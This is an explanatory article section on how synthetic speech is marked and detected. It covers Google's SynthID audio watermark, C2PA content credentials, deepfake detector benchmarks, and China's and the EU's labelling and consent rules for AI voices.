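### What Google discloses about its marks

Google marks all its Gemini speech with the audio version of SynthID. By Google's description, the system adds the watermark to a spectrogram of the audio, then converts the spectrogram back into sound. Google designed the watermark to survive added noise, MP3 compression and changes of speed, but the description doesn't include a detection rate for narration played over music or down a phone line.

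Content credentials instead use a signed statement of a file's origin. The software that makes the file attaches this statement and a hash, a short number calculated from the file's contents, and signs both with a cryptographic key. Anyone can recalculate the hash and check the signature, so they can detect a change to even one sample of the audio unless the file has been signed again.

Signed credentials are more reliable evidence than a watermark score but much easier to lose. When a pipeline mixes narration with music and exports a new file, the credentials are lost unless the program supports them and signs a new statement. A watermark can survive the export but holds very little information. The code has good reason to require both, because each makes up for some of the other's weakness.

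It is unclear whether Google's ready-made and designed voices meet the code's requirement for signed metadata on synthetic audio in general. Constantin mentions content credentials only for cloned voices, and IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, says that only the C2PA standard fits the code's description. Google may have extended its credentials to the other voices since September. If it hasn't, most Gemini narration has only one of the two marks that Google agreed to use.

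### Detecting speech without a mark

Other detectors look for traces that speech models leave by accident, such as unnatural detail in high frequencies. Developers train these detectors on real and synthetic recordings, so they can in principle catch speech from a company that adds no watermark. But a new model may not leave the traces the detectors learned to recognise.

The Deepfake-Eval-2024 benchmark tested this with clips that circulated online in 2024. Freely available audio detectors scored 48% lower on it than on older benchmarks. On the measure used, 1 is perfect and guessing gives 0.5, so a detector that began near 1 would end up close to guessing. Commercial detectors and those retrained on the new clips did better, but still worse than forensic experts.

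Speech models and some detectors have improved a great deal since 2024, so these results are a poor guide to how well today's detectors would recognise Eleven v4. They do show that a detector's high score on old recordings can be a poor predictor of its performance on new ones. Anyone buying a detector should test it on recent speech, with the compression and background noise they expect. A flag from a detector is a reason to investigate a clip, but it is rarely enough to accuse somebody of faking it.

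Watermarks are easier to detect than other signs of synthetic speech because a company added them deliberately. Speech from a developer who ignores the law has no watermark, so detectors that don't rely on watermarks are most needed there.

### China's rules

China has required labels on AI-generated content since 1 September 2025. As in Europe, its rules combine a label that people can notice with one that software can read. For audio, the label for people can be a spoken notice or the rhythm of "AI" in Morse code (short-long, short-short). The label for software goes in the file's metadata. China encourages watermarks but doesn't require them.

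The biggest difference is that Article 50 does not apply to online platforms that only host other people's content, while Chinese platforms have to check uploads for metadata. If the metadata contains a label, they tell users that the content is AI-generated. If there is no metadata but the uploader declares the use of AI, or the platform detects signs of it, they label the content as possibly synthetic or suspected to be synthetic.

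Those categories reflect uncertain evidence more accurately than a yes-or-no label, but a false alarm still publicly casts doubt on a genuine recording. The rules also forbid maliciously removing, altering, forging or hiding labels. This addresses the gap in the flood video example, where the European broadcaster can lose the speech company's mark without breaching Article 50.

A Chinese provider can supply audio without the audible label if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling. The provider must then keep records for at least six months. This suits a pipeline that generates narration sentence by sentence, because the user can put a single notice at the start of the finished video instead of one before every sentence.

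### What a label can't do for the speaker

A label identifies a voice as synthetic, but it doesn't show that the voice's owner agreed to its use. A company that clones a narrator's voice without permission and labels every clip correctly may satisfy Article 50 while taking the narrator's work. The European Commission says that a label doesn't make an unlawful deepfake lawful, and that data protection law and rights over a person's voice still apply.

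The mark may not help the narrator find out who made the copy either. According to the guidelines, marks should record how content was made, not who made it, and companies shouldn't process information about the creator for this purpose. This protects dissidents who use a synthetic voice to avoid being recognised. But a narrator who finds an unauthorised clip may learn only which company's model produced it, and then has to persuade that company or a court to identify the customer.

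A label also does not show whether the voice's owner agreed to the tone. Listeners who know that a sobbing or threatening voice clone is synthetic may still associate the performance with that person.

The AI Act does make consent decisive in one case. The Digital Omnibus amended it to ban, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate realistic sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. According to the European Union's explanation of the amendment, the ban covers audio, including a credible imitation that doesn't fully match the person's real voice. A provider can also break the law if its system makes such material easy to produce and lacks adequate safeguards. For other uses of a copied voice, the speaker has to rely on data protection law, national personality rights or a contract.
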